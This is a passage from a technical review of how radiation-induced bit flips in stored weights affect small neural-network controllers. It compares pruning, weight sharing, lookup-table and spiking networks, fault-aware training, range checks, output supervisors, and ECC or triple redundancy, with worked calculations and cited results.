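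Extra memory can also hold complete copies of a small controller instead of extra neurons. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that taking the median of the copies' outputs requires far fewer copies than averaging them. If one of three copies sends an enormous command, the average is enormous too, but the median is still one of the two normal commands.

For example, a controller with 40,000 bits, of which 2% are fatal, has a 0.8% chance of failure at p = 10⁻⁵. With three copies and a median, at least two copies must fail for the system to fail, which has a chance of about 3 × 0.008² = 0.02%. Tripling the memory triples the number of flips but makes failure about 40 times less likely. This holds only if a single strike cannot damage two copies, the circuit that takes the median works correctly, and the computer reloads a faulty copy before a second one fails.

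## How connectivity and network type change sensitivity

Like widening or deepening a controller, changing how its neurons connect changes how many bits it stores. It also changes how far an error spreads. A designer can delete connections, use one weight for many connections, or replace the weights with tables of stored outputs.

### Removing connections

An error in a weight has no effect when its input is zero, so a neuron with few active inputs accumulates little error. Deleting a connection, called pruning, has the same effect as keeping its input at zero. Pruning can also free the memory that held the weight, leaving no stored weight for a particle to corrupt. Designers often prune the weights closest to zero and then retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy.

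The argument against pruning is that the remaining weights carry more of the signal, so damage to any one of them matters more. To compare the two effects, suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and its eight-bit weights follow a bell curve around zero with a typical size of 32. A random flip changes the neuron's sum by about 52 (root mean square), whichever weight it hits.

| Connections kept | Weight bits | Typical sum | Error from one flip, relative to the sum | Expected squared relative error at equal bit error rate |
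|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 800 | 320 | 16% | 1 |
| Largest 50 | 400 | 308 | 17% | 0.54 |
| Largest 10 | 80 | 212 | 25% | 0.23 |

Deleting the smaller half of the weights barely increases the damage per flip, because those weights contributed little to the sum. With only ten connections left, each flip does about one and a half times as much relative damage, but flips are a tenth as frequent. The calculation does not include retraining, which changes the remaining weights.

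Deleting weights reduces the number of bits that can flip only if the program stops storing those weights. Many programs keep them as zeros, and a flip in a zero's sign bit changes it to −128, which restores the connection with a large wrong weight. A compact format stores each remaining weight with the index of its input, which takes seven bits for 100 inputs. The ten remaining 8-bit weights then need 150 bits instead of 80, and a flip in an index applies a correct weight to the wrong input.

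Bacellar and colleagues compared dense and sparse networks of equal stored size, with 0% to 99% of the connections removed. Networks missing at least 90% of their connections consistently outperformed dense ones as the bit error rate rose. Networks of equal size have the same expected number of flips at a given error rate, so the sparse networks must have lost less accuracy per flip.

Part of this advantage may come from the storage format. If each 32-bit weight is stored with a 16-bit position, a sparse network has a third fewer weights than a dense one of the same stored size, and so a third fewer dangerous exponent bits. The paper describes flips in the weights but not in the positions. Errors also spread less in a sparse network. With 90% of the connections removed, each hidden neuron in the digit network feeds an average of about one of the ten class scores, so an enormous output corrupts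 about one score instead of all ten.

Other bit-flip tests support the argument against pruning when damage is measured per flip. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues pruned their road-scene network, the share of pixels changed by a flip in the top exponent bit rose from 35% to 51% with ReLU and from 18% to 21% with sigmoid. Part of the ReLU increase occurred because the share of parameters that such a flip turns into NaN or infinity rose from 8% to 13%.

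### Pruning, running time and stuck weights

Structured pruning removes whole neurons or, in an image network, whole channels (the outputs of single filters). This leaves a smaller ordinary network, so the positions of the remaining weights don't have to be stored. In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) applied structured pruning to ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, two image classifiers that they trained to recognise land use in satellite images. They removed 14.9% of the remaining channels in each of ten rounds, retraining each time, until 20% were left. At every stage they injected 102,600 flips, one per image.

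As Vinck and colleagues pruned more of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a bit flip became more likely to change the predicted class. However, the smallest networks needed less than a fifth of the original calculations, which left less time for a particle to strike while the chip processed an image. When they combined the two effects, the failure rate per hour stayed about the same for ResNet-18 and fell slightly for MobileNetV2.

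They also describe two earlier studies of pruning, which here means removing individual connections. Guillemé and colleagues (2025) found that pruning generally made a network more sensitive to a single fault. Goldstein and colleagues (2020) concluded that it could improve reliability, but the two results are compatible because Goldstein's team allowed for the pruned network's smaller number of calculations.

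In the experiment by Vinck and colleagues, the flips hit the circuits that do the calculations, because they assumed that error correction protects the main memory. Each fault therefore lasted for one image at most. In an unprotected controller, exposure depends on the number of stored bits, not on running time. If every layer keeps a fifth of its neurons, the number of weights between two layers falls to about a twenty-fifth, because each remaining neuron also has a fifth as many inputs. Pruning would then reduce failures as long as it made a persistent flip less than 25 times as harmful. The experiment did not measure how pruning changes the harm from a persistent flip.

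Stuck weights are a separate kind of fault, and pruning had no clear effect on how well a small digit classifier tolerated them. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) set growing shares of the weights left after pruning to zero in a classifier trained to resist deliberately altered images. With 40% of those weights stuck, accuracy over five runs averaged 70% without pruning, 94% with 40% of the connections pruned, and 72% with 80% pruned. The unpruned network's standard deviation was 31 percentage points.

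This is weak evidence about bit flips, because a weight being stuck at zero only removes its contribution, whereas a flip can make the weight far too large. Comparing networks at equal percentages of lost weights also favours the pruned ones, because losing 40% of the weights that remain after 80% pruning removes only 8% of the original number.

Controllers may be good candidates for pruning. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* cites earlier work that removed at least 95% of the weights from control networks without lowering their scores.

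### One weight used at many positions

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image or a series of readings and applies the same weights at every position. Suppose a controller applies a five-weight filter to the last 20 readings from a gyroscope. The filter fits in 16 positions, so the layer has 16 outputs but only five weights. A fully connected layer with the same 20 inputs and 16 outputs would have 20 × 16 = 320 weights.

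At the same bit error rate, the filter collects 64 times fewer flips, but each one affects all 16 outputs instead of one. Let v be the variance of the error in a weight, and let every input be 1. Each output of the filter then has an error variance of 5v, compared with 20v in the fully connected layer. If the next layer averages the 16 outputs, the variances of the averages are

fully connected: 20v / 16 = 1.25v

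convolutional: 5v

Averaging removes much of the independent error but none of the shared error, so the filter does four times worse even though it has fewer wrong weights. Real readings differ from position to position, which makes the shared errors less similar and reduces this disadvantage.

Filters are also sensitive in tests of one-bit networks. *Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) reports a test on a LeNet with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, with bits flipped in one layer at a time. The convolutional layers appeared more susceptible, but they also come earlier in the network, so the test does not separate the effect of weight sharing from that of position. In every layer, stuck-at faults did more harm than bit flips.

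Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy losses of up to 10% from permanent faults in quantised networks with convolutional layers, and concluded that such networks are much less robust than commonly believed (*Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*). The Virginia Tech thesis's results for convolutional networks do not show whether weight sharing affects sensitivity, because exponent flips alone could explain them.

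### Shortcuts and normalisation

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

output = x + F(x)

Suppose x is 1 and F(x) is 0.3. If a fault silences F, the output falls from 1.3 to 1.0, whereas a layer without the shortcut would output nothing. The shortcut does not help if the fault makes F enormous, and it also carries earlier errors past layers that might have removed them. If F multiplies an incoming error by g and the result is unrelated to the original error, the gain λ in the depth formula becomes

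λ² = 1 + g²

This is never less than 1, so errors from early layers do not shrink in absolute size. But the shortcut also preserves the correct signal, so the relative error does not necessarily grow faster than in a plain network.

Experiments do not yet show which effect is larger. In the U-Net, errors in the first layers reached the output through skip connections, which suggests that shortcuts can do harm. The Virginia Tech thesis's comparison of large classifiers suggests that they can help, but it does not separate the effect of shortcuts from that of normalisation or network size. Bacellar and colleagues suggest that residual connections and careful normalisation may stop errors from growing in deep networks, but they tested neither. A clean comparison would require training networks of the same width and depth with and without shortcuts, then injecting the same flips into both.

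Normalisation can also increase or reduce sensitivity to bit flips. The mean and variance that batch normalisation stores do not adjust when a fault produces an enormous sum, so the sum remains enormous.

Layer normalisation recalculates the mean and variance from the current values at every step. If 63 of 64 sums are close to 1 or −1 and a fault raises the last to 1,000, layer normalisation reduces the faulty value to 7.9, because no normalised value among 64 can exceed √63. But it also moves the 63 correct values to between about −0.12 and −0.13, so nearly all their information is lost unless later calculations are very precise. A controller may therefore avoid an extreme command but still lose control of the machine.

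### Searching for a fault-tolerant architecture

Ning, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *FTT-NAS*, had a program search for connection patterns that tolerate faults. The program builds an image classifier from repeated blocks. For each node in a block, it picks two earlier nodes as inputs and chooses an operation for each connection from 11 options, including several convolutions, a shortcut and no connection at all. It then injects faults and scores the result:

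score = (1 − α) · accuracy without faults + α · accuracy with faults

For weight faults, α was 0.2. The faults were stuck weights, as in memristor hardware. Most were stuck at zero and the rest at the largest value in the range. Ning and colleagues also trained all the networks in the table with faults present.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with 8% of weights stuck |
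|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 92.0% | 60.8% |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 | 91.1% | 58.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.3 | 86.3% | 35.7% |
| Found by search | 2.7 | 90.8% | 69.6% |
| Found by search, with more channels | 10.8 | 92.1% | 79.3% |

The network found by the search also outperformed the three standard ones under random bit flips, so its advantage was not limited to stuck weights. Connection pattern and choice of operations matter separately from size. With the same training and share of stuck weights, one randomly chosen architecture with about 1.8 million parameters reached 46% accuracy, while another with about 1.9 million reached 64%.

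Searching for a network structure without fault training was less successful. With 4% of weights stuck, the resulting network scored 54% and an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 65%, though ResNet-18 had nearly four times as many parameters.

The search that targeted weight faults selected ordinary convolutions over separable ones, which split the calculation into smaller steps. Ning and colleagues suspect that the range of the weights explains this. The weights in the separable steps were typically three to four times as large, so a weight stuck at the limit of the range would have a larger error. This explanation agrees with the finding that a number format should cover no more than the range the weights need.

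MobileNet-V2's ranking for fault tolerance depends heavily on the type and number of faults. With ordinary training, it was the most fragile of the three standard networks that Ning and colleagues tested, yet Vinck and colleagues calculated that its failure rate was two to three times lower than ResNet-18's. Vinck's team injected one flip per image into the calculations, whereas Ning's team damaged several per cent of the weights or, in another test, hundreds of calculations per image. MobileNet-V2 also needs far fewer calculations than ResNet-18, which lowers its failure rate per hour but does not help when a fixed share of its weights is wrong.

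### Replacing weights with lookup tables

A lookup-table network contains no weights to multiply. Each neuron is a small table that receives K bits, reads them as an address and outputs the single bit stored there. A table with two inputs might look like this:

| Input bits | Stored output |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 |

If a particle flips the entry for 01 in a two-input table, the table gives a wrong answer only for that input. A table with K inputs has 2^K entries, so one flip affects one input pattern in 2^K, or one in 64 when K = 6. A flipped weight, by contrast, affects every calculation in which its input is not zero.

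A set of thresholds first converts each sensor reading into bits. With thresholds at −5, 0 and 5 degrees, a tilt of 2 degrees exceeds the lower two and becomes 1, 1, 0. The output bits of the tables in one layer form the addresses for the tables in the next, and the network counts the ones in the last layer's output. A classifier picks the class with the highest count. In a controller, each motor has its own group of tables, and a final table converts the group's count into a command.

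The figure of 1 in 64 is an average. If a robot's inputs form one pattern 30% of the time, a flip in that pattern's entry makes the table wrong 30% of the time. Larger tables have no advantage at the same bit error rate, p. A table with 64 entries has 64p flips on average and reads each entry one time in 64, so its output is wrong with probability p, the same as for a table with four entries. Tables have an advantage over weights because they read only one stored bit for each answer, while a neuron with six one-bit weights uses all six.

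Bacellar and colleagues tested table networks on the same four tasks as their other networks. Accuracy fell by 2% with 10% of the stored bits wrong, and by 8% with 20% wrong. It fell to chance only when half the bits were wrong. Floating-point networks had collapsed at 1%, and one-bit networks failed at a slightly higher error rate. The comparison networks were standard convolutional networks, so the gap also includes differences in structure.

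Ordinary radiation produces error rates far below 10% or 20%. At the reference rate of 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, an unprotected memory would take about 300 years to reach 10% wrong bits and about 700 years to reach 20%. After a month without a reload, p is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, more than 3,000 times lower than 10%. Bacellar and colleagues measured no average loss in the table networks up to p = 10⁻⁴, but their one-bit networks were also usable at that rate. The table networks' extra margin would therefore matter much less in normal service than it does at 10% or 20%.

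Networks with an even number of table layers partly recovered as p approached 100%. When every stored bit and every address bit is inverted, the two errors can cancel if the table stores opposite answers for opposite addresses. Radiation cannot produce this state because it also flips wrong bits back, so the share of wrong bits levels off at one half.

Table networks also use less memory, so they would have fewer flips at the same p. The digit version takes up 6 kibibytes, compared with 25 for the one-bit network and 795 for the FP32 network. At p = 10⁻⁵, they would average 0.5, 2 and 65 flips respectively.

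A real device has to store which signals each table reads, as well as the table contents. On an FPGA with SRAM configuration memory, a flip in this connection data can connect a table to the wrong signal. In a controller, the final table holds whole commands, so a flip in the top bit of one entry can cause a large error in the command whenever the count selects that entry.

### What lookup tables give up

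On simulated robots, the loss in performance depends on the task. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* gives these median scores, in thousands of points, for ten trained controllers of each kind:

| Robot task | Floating-point weights | Two- or three-bit weights | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 11.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Hopper | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
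| Walker2d | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Tables matched floating-point weights on every task except HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot must run fast. With the table controller, the robot still ran, but more slowly. Increasing each layer from 1,024 tables to 16,384 and using finer sensor thresholds raised the controller's score above 10.3. With six inputs per table, the added tables also increase the stored entries from about 131,000 bits to 2.1 million, so the larger controller would have 16 times as many bit flips.

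Training takes much more computation than running the finished controller and is currently practical only in simulation. The published robustness test added noise to the sensor readings rather than flipping table entries. Bacellar and colleagues tested flips, but only on classification. They note that tables alone cannot yet replace large convolutional networks or the transformers used for language.

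### Are brain-like networks inherently fault tolerant?

Engineers often credit neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the brain's neurons and synapses, with a natural tolerance of faults. Schuman, Mitchell and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience and Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks for Neuromorphic Systems*, tested this by damaging spiking networks trained in four ways:

- Whetstone trains an ordinary network and gradually sharpens its activation functions into steps, so that each neuron either sends a spike or does not.
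- SLAYER adjusts both the weights and the delays of a spiking network by following the slope of the error.
- EONS evolves small networks with few connections and many loops.
- Reservoir computing leaves a random spiking network unchanged and trains only a final step that interprets its spikes.

They trained 100 networks with each method on three small classification tasks (iris species, wine types and breast tumours), then deleted between 10% and 90% of the synapses at random. For each of three methods, the table shows the accuracy of the most resilient network before and after losing 30% of its synapses.

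| Method | Iris | Wine | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whetstone | 92% to 84% (680 synapses) | 98% to 93% (860) | 97% to 96% (1,000) |
| SLAYER | 84% to 64% (140) | 97% to 92% (320) | 96% to 87% (640) |
| EONS | 94% to 62% (19) | 97% to 66% (56) | 94% to 74% (67) |

The reservoir networks did worst, losing much of their accuracy with only 10% of their synapses gone. The published table lists nearly the same figures for these networks on all three tasks, which is probably a mistake, but the plotted results also show accuracy falling steeply on each task.

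These differences contradict the idea that spiking networks are fault tolerant by nature. Size explains part of them. A Whetstone network that has lost 90% of its synapses still has more synapses than the intact EONS network for the same task. On the wine task, the EONS network's accuracy dropped to 66% after it lost 17 synapses, while the SLAYER network lost 32 with no drop in accuracy. But size cannot explain why the reservoir networks failed first, since they had about 500 synapses. Whetstone also used ten output neurons per class, so losing one connection to the output mattered less.

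Small differences in the table mean little because the wine test had about 59 samples, so one sample changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, and Schuman and colleagues tried only one random set of deletions per network at each failure rate. Deleting a synapse is also a milder fault than a bit flip that makes a weight too large.

They also evolved EONS networks with a score that gave 90% of its weight to the average accuracy of ten damaged copies. With 30% of the synapses deleted, the best network's accuracy rose from 62% to 76% on irises, from 66% to 72% on wine and from 74% to 83% on breast cancer. The more resilient network had fewer synapses than the original on wine (49 instead of 56) and breast cancer (49 instead of 67), so the improvement on those two tasks must have come from better connections or weights, not just from spare synapses. Dimovska and colleagues had left open which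 explanation applied to their pole-balancing networks.

### Newer tests of spiking networks

Spiking neurons store values that ordinary neurons lack, including a firing threshold, the accumulated input, and a decay constant that sets how much of that input remains after each step. In *Training-Time Fault Injector for Spiking Neural Networks*, Ulucay (2025) injected single bit flips and stuck-at faults during training. Faults in weights, firing thresholds and decay constants reduced accuracy the most. Faults in the accumulated input did less harm because the network constantly recalculates it.

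Decay constants are sensitive to bit flips. For example, if a decay constant of 0.9 is stored in 32-bit floating point, flipping its lowest exponent bit doubles it to 1.8. A network can often tolerate such a change in an ordinary weight, but a decay constant of 1.8 nearly doubles the neuron's accumulated input at every step, so the neuron soon fires constantly unless the program limits the constant to 1.

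The task mattered as much as the type of fault. Ulucay's network for handwritten digits recorded by an event camera lost almost no accuracy, while two networks for spoken digits lost up to about 1.5 percentage points from stuck-at faults. Faults late in training did more damage than early ones because the network had less time to compensate.

*State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that stuck synapses reduced accuracy much more if they appeared after training than if they were present during it. Flipping 6.67% of the input pixels reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 95% to 62%. Networks that keep learning in service can sometimes compensate for faults in their weights, as Nijsink and colleagues found with the ODIN processor, but this ability comes from the continued learning rather than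 the use of spikes.

Copying the brain's redundancy can also make a network perform worse. Toeter's *Increasing Simulated Radiation Robustness of Graph Spiking Neural Networks* describes a spiking network that picks a set of linked points in a graph, a calculation that could help coordinate a swarm of satellites. Adding spare neurons made the network more robust when each neuron had a 0.5% to 25% chance of dying at every time step, but worsened its results when the chance was below 0.5%. Ordinary radiation causes failures at a far lower rate than that, so a redundancy scheme that works under extreme damage still needs testing at realistic rates.

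### Networks with memory

Recurrent networks feed some of their outputs back in at the next step, which lets a controller remember earlier readings. They are common in control, but there seem to be no direct measurements of how flips in their stored weights affect them, even for the two standard types, LSTM and GRU. The evolved spiking networks are the closest substitute because many of them contain loops, but the published tests do not compare them with similar networks without loops.

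Simple arithmetic suggests that the feedback weights deserve particular attention. Take a neuron whose memory h follows

h(t+1) = a · h(t) + x(t)

With a constant input of 1, h settles at 1/(1 − a). If the program stores a as the integer 115 with a scale of 1/128, a is 0.898 and h settles at 9.8. Flipping bit 3 turns 115 into 123, which raises a by 7% but makes h settle at 25.6. Flipping bit 2 instead makes h settle at 14.2. The same flips in a weight outside the loop would change that weight's contribution by 7% and 3%.

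LSTM and GRU networks may be less exposed to this problem because they calculate the factor a at every step and keep it between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid. A wrong weight can still push that factor close to 1, so old readings barely fade, or close to 0, so they are lost almost at once.

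## How training and memory protection reduce the damage

After choosing a controller's size and connections, a designer can still reduce the damage from flipped bits. Training can prepare the network to work with wrong weights, and memory protection can correct the weights before they do much harm. Training takes computing time on the ground but adds nothing to the finished device. Protection adds stored bits or processor work, though little of either for a controller of a few kilobytes.

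### Training with flipped bits

Fault-aware training exposes a network to bit flips while it learns, much as including flipped copies in the score helped the evolved pole-balancing networks. One training step runs as follows:

1. Copy the weights, convert the copy to the format the device will use, and flip random bits in it.
2. Run a batch of training examples through the damaged copy.
3. Compute the loss.
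4. Work out how a small change in each weight would change that loss.
5. Apply the corrections to the clean weights and discard the damaged copy.

If w stands for the clean weights, w̃ for the damaged ones and η for the step size, the update is

w ← w − η · ∇L(w̃)

A bit flip changes a weight abruptly, so it gives training no gradient to follow. The usual solution treats the error w̃ − w, the difference between the damaged weight and the clean one, as a constant, so a small change in w changes w̃ by the same amount. Each training step flips different bits, and over thousands of steps training lowers the average loss across many damaged copies of the network.

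Flipping a given bit changes large and small integer weights by the same amount, so shifting magnitude from one weight to another helps only if it allows a smaller scale. Suppose two weights with inputs of 1 must add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 need a format that reaches 1, so a sign-bit flip changes the sum by about 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 need a format that reaches only 0.5, so the same flip changes the sum by about 0.5. Both pairs give the correct sum without faults, but the second has a quarter of the expected squared error when flips occur. Training can also find stored values that still work after a flip, such as 48 instead of 32 in the one-weight robot.

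Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues measured how much fault-aware training helped two image classifiers with eight-bit weights (*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, 2025). One was a small network for handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the other was MobileNetV2, trained on small colour photographs. They flipped a set number of random bits for each image and raised that number until the networks did no better than chance. If a 1% loss of accuracy is acceptable, MobileNetV2 withstood three times as many flips with fault-aware training as with ordinary training, and the small network withstood just over 50% more. Fault-aware training did not reduce the accuracy of either network when there were no faults.

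A deployed controller may gain less from training with injected flips. Vinck and colleagues used the same number of flips in training and testing, whereas a controller in orbit runs with no flips most of the time and an unknown number later. They also flipped bits in the layers' inputs and outputs, so their result does not isolate the effect of flips in stored weights. They assumed that hardware protects the 32-bit biases and running sums, because enormous errors there made training unstable. Those 32-bit values were the most sensitive part of their ordinary networks.

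A network that tolerates three times as many flips can run three times as long between reloads, but reloading an ordinary network three times as often would limit the damage equally well without retraining. Fault-aware training is therefore most useful where reloading is difficult or many flips can arrive between reloads.

### Drone policies trained for faulty memory

*BERRY* applied the method to drones that fly to a destination around obstacles. The drones learn by trial and error, using a network that estimates the future reward of each possible action. Every training step runs the network once with clean weights and once with flipped bits, and both results update the clean weights:

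w ← w − η · (∇L(w) + ∇L(w̃))

The clean pass keeps the network accurate when no bits are wrong. The table gives the share of simulated flights that reached the destination, averaged over 500 patterns of wrong bits. The second column shows how long unprotected memory would take to reach each bit error rate at the reference rate of 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day.

| Bit error rate | Time to reach it | Ordinary training | Fault-aware training |
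|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 days | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 years | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 27 years | 33.0% | 74.8% |

These tests include feedback, so they are more relevant to a controller than tests on classifiers. But the faults come from running the memory at a low voltage to save energy. At a given voltage, the same cells fail every time, so writing the correct value back does not repair them. A drone can therefore learn to work around the faults of its own chip. At a very low voltage, 6,000 training steps on the faulty chip raised the success rate from 64% to 85%. Radiation hits different bits each time, so only the training with random flips applies to it.

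That training also worked on fault patterns measured on real chips, including one in which the wrong bits lined up in columns. This suggests that a network trained on independent flips can cope with some clustering. The drone's network takes up 1.1 megabytes, so a bit error rate of 0.01% means roughly 900 wrong bits, compared with four in a 40,000-bit motor controller.

### Range checks and clipping

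A range check compares each weight with the lowest and highest values that training produced. The program can skip a weight outside that range or clip it to the nearest limit. This works very well for floating-point weights, where the worst flip makes a weight enormous. If every weight in a controller is smaller than 2 in magnitude, the top exponent bit is always zero, so the program can set that bit to zero whenever it reads a weight. This repairs the worst flip exactly and takes no extra memory.

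Eight-bit weights are harder to check because a wrong value usually still falls within the normal range. Suppose the trained weights run from −127 to 127. A sign-bit flip turns 30 into −98, which a range check misses because it is within those limits. If the trained weights only run from −40 to 40, the check catches both −98 and 94, the result of flipping bit 6 instead. A range check on integers therefore detects errors only when the trained weights leave part of the format's range unused.

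How much of the available range the weights fill explains why limiting their values helped in one study and made almost no difference in another. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of drones and simulated agents that learn together, and applied much the same range check to the weights as in the earlier navigation tests. With faults present, the check raised the success rate on a grid-navigation task by a factor of 3.3 and let the drones fly 1.4 times as far, while adding less than 2.7% to running time. The grid network's eight-bit weights filled only a narrow part of the available range. Ma and Bloom gave every neuron a scale that fitted its weights, and in their networks, clipping the weights and the neurons' sums made almost no difference.

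Other methods limit the values passed between layers. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, designed RedNet, which replaces the rectifier with

output = log(1 + x) if 0 < x ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise

The logarithm shrinks large errors, and a neuron outputs zero if its sum exceeds the limit θ. RedNet also attaches small classifiers to its intermediate layers and stops as soon as one is confident enough, so errors in later layers cannot affect that answer.

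Wang and colleagues tested RedNet on five satellite-image tasks, using an emulator that places flips according to the memory's physical layout. With 500 flipped bits, the unprotected networks lost at least ten percentage points of accuracy in more than 20% of trials on two tasks, while RedNet never did. The networks stored their weights in eight bits, so a bounded activation can help even when the weights have no floating-point exponents.

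RedNet is less suited to motor control because a controller that outputs a torque has no confidence score, so it cannot stop early. For networks that predict a number, Ma and Bloom tested only RedNet's activation function. The function reduced the extra error by about 10% over the full range of damage, but it did slightly worse than no protection when fewer than 1% of bits were wrong.

### Watching the output for errors

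In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a small second network to check a classifier's scores for signs of damage. When an undamaged digit classifier recognises a seven, for example, it also gives fairly high scores to one and nine and a very low score to six. If a flip makes it mistake a five for a seven, the other scores don't fit that pattern. The second network then raises an alarm, and the computer can reload the weights and try again.

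The supervisor judged 90% to 96% of cases correctly across five image classifiers and added only about 1% to their parameter counts. But its ten-class version has about 17,300 parameters, more than three times as many as a 5,000-parameter controller, and radiation can flip bits in the supervisor's parameters too.

False alarms would also be a problem. Half of the test cases in Cano-Páez and colleagues' data were errors, whereas in service almost every answer is correct. Their best supervisor raised a false alarm in 2.6% of healthy cases, which at 50 decisions a second would be more than one false alarm every second. The method also applies only to controllers that choose among several actions, because a controller with a single output has no pattern of scores to check.

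### Protecting only the most sensitive bits

Designers can use bit-ranking tools such as FKeras to find the bits that do the most harm when flipped, and protect only those. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, instead ranked whole weights by how much they contribute to the output. They kept three copies of the top 1%, which adds 2% to the stored weights. Under bit flips, the accuracy of the image classifier AlexNet fell by at most 2%. When they chose the protected 1% by size, accuracy dropped below 30%.

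This is weak evidence for leaving the other 99% unprotected. According to the published procedure, the flips hit only the weights that the ranking had selected, and majority voting always corrects one wrong copy out of three. The procedure also always flips bit 29 of a 32-bit floating-point number, which only shrinks a typical trained weight almost to zero. It never flips the top exponent bit, which is far more dangerous.

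Protecting a bit position in every weight is easier to justify. In a floating-point controller with 5,000 weights, two extra copies of each top exponent bit add 10,000 bits to the original 160,000, or about 6%. For eight-bit weights, Ma and Bloom grouped the sign bits into separate words and applied SECDED only to those. This added 1.6% to the memory, compared with 12.5% for SECDED on every bit. With up to 1% of bits wrong, protecting only the sign bits removed 36% of the extra error, while full SECDED removed 51%.

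The saving is worthwhile in a network with millions of weights. In a controller with 40,000 bits, it amounts to about 550 bytes.

### What full protection costs

SECDED commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which makes a 72-bit word. It fails to correct a word only if at least two bits flip before scrubbing restores the correct values. A 72-bit word contains 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of bits. At the reference rate, with daily scrubbing and independent flips, the chance of two flips in the same word is

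2,556 × (10⁻⁶)² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ per day

Triple modular redundancy fails if the same bit flips in two of the three copies. The chance of this is 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit per day. The table compares a pole-balancing controller that has 23 nine-bit weights to a controller that has 5,000 eight-bit weights.

| | 207 bits | 40,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bits added by SECDED | 32 | 5,000 |
| Bits added by three copies | 414 | 80,000 |
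| Chance of any flip in a day, unprotected | 0.02% | 4% |
| Chance of an uncorrectable error in a day, SECDED | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of an uncorrectable error in a day, three copies | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Under these assumptions, the larger controller with SECDED would have one uncorrectable error about every 1,700 years and need 625 bytes of extra memory. Keeping three copies of the weights would take ten kilobytes of extra memory and fail even less often.

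The scrubbing interval has to be short enough for the worst radiation the device will meet. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, cite a rate of up to 10⁻² upsets per bit per day in geostationary orbit during extreme solar events. At that rate, each 72-bit word would average 0.72 flips between daily scrubs, and many words would have two or more. Scrubbing once a minute would reduce uncorrectable errors in the 40,000-bit controller to about one every nine days at the same upset rate.

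### How bursts defeat SECDED

The calculation fails if one particle flips several neighbouring bits, because two of them can be in the same word. In Ma and Bloom's burst model, the probability that a strike flips m bits is proportional to m^(−2.2), up to a maximum of 256. About 67% of strikes flip one bit, but these account for a quarter of all flipped bits. The 5% of strikes that flip eight or more bits account for 43%.

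If the reference rate counts flipped bits and each strike flips 2.65 bits on average, the 45,000 bits of the SECDED-protected controller receive 0.017 strikes a day. A third of these strikes flip at least two neighbouring bits, which causes an uncorrectable error about every six months instead of every 1,700 years. SECDED detects double errors, so the computer can reload the weights. However, three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere in the word, and the hardware then flips a correct bit.

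Interleaving spreads each word out so that neighbouring memory cells belong to different words. With four words A, B, C and D, the cells run A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2 and so on. A burst of up to four bits then puts no more than one error into each word, and SECDED corrects them all. The same burst model gives these intervals for the 40,000-bit controller:

| Faults and memory layout | Average time between uncorrectable errors |
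|---|---|
| Independent flips | 1,700 years |
| Bursts, no interleaving | 6 months |
| Bursts, 4 words interleaved | 1.8 years |
| Bursts, 16 words interleaved | 9 years |

Very long bursts limit the benefit of interleaving, and how common they are depends on the chip. Wang and colleagues used a fault pattern from neutron tests in which the longest burst had eight bits and about 13% of strikes flipped more than one bit. Interleaving eight words would protect against every burst in that pattern. Triple modular redundancy handles bursts of any length if the three copies are far enough apart that one strike cannot reach two of them.

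### Should small networks simply be protected?

Given these overheads, a small controller probably has little need for a fault-tolerant network. Its memory is small enough that protecting all of it takes little extra storage, and the designer then doesn't need to consider which weights are sensitive. Fully protecting a large network is harder because extra copies of its weights could take up gigabytes.

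Commodity parts often have no ECC, but this is a serious obstacle only for larger networks, because software can protect a small controller. According to Wang and colleagues, ECC memory needs support from the memory chip, the processor and the motherboard, and Intel disables it in many desktop processors. Without ECC, the program can keep three copies of the weights in ordinary memory and use the majority value, or it can compute a checksum before each command and reload the weights from a clean copy if the checksum does not match. Checking 5,000 bytes 50 times a second means reading 250 kilobytes a second, which even a modest processor can manage. A wrong weight would then rarely affect more than one command.

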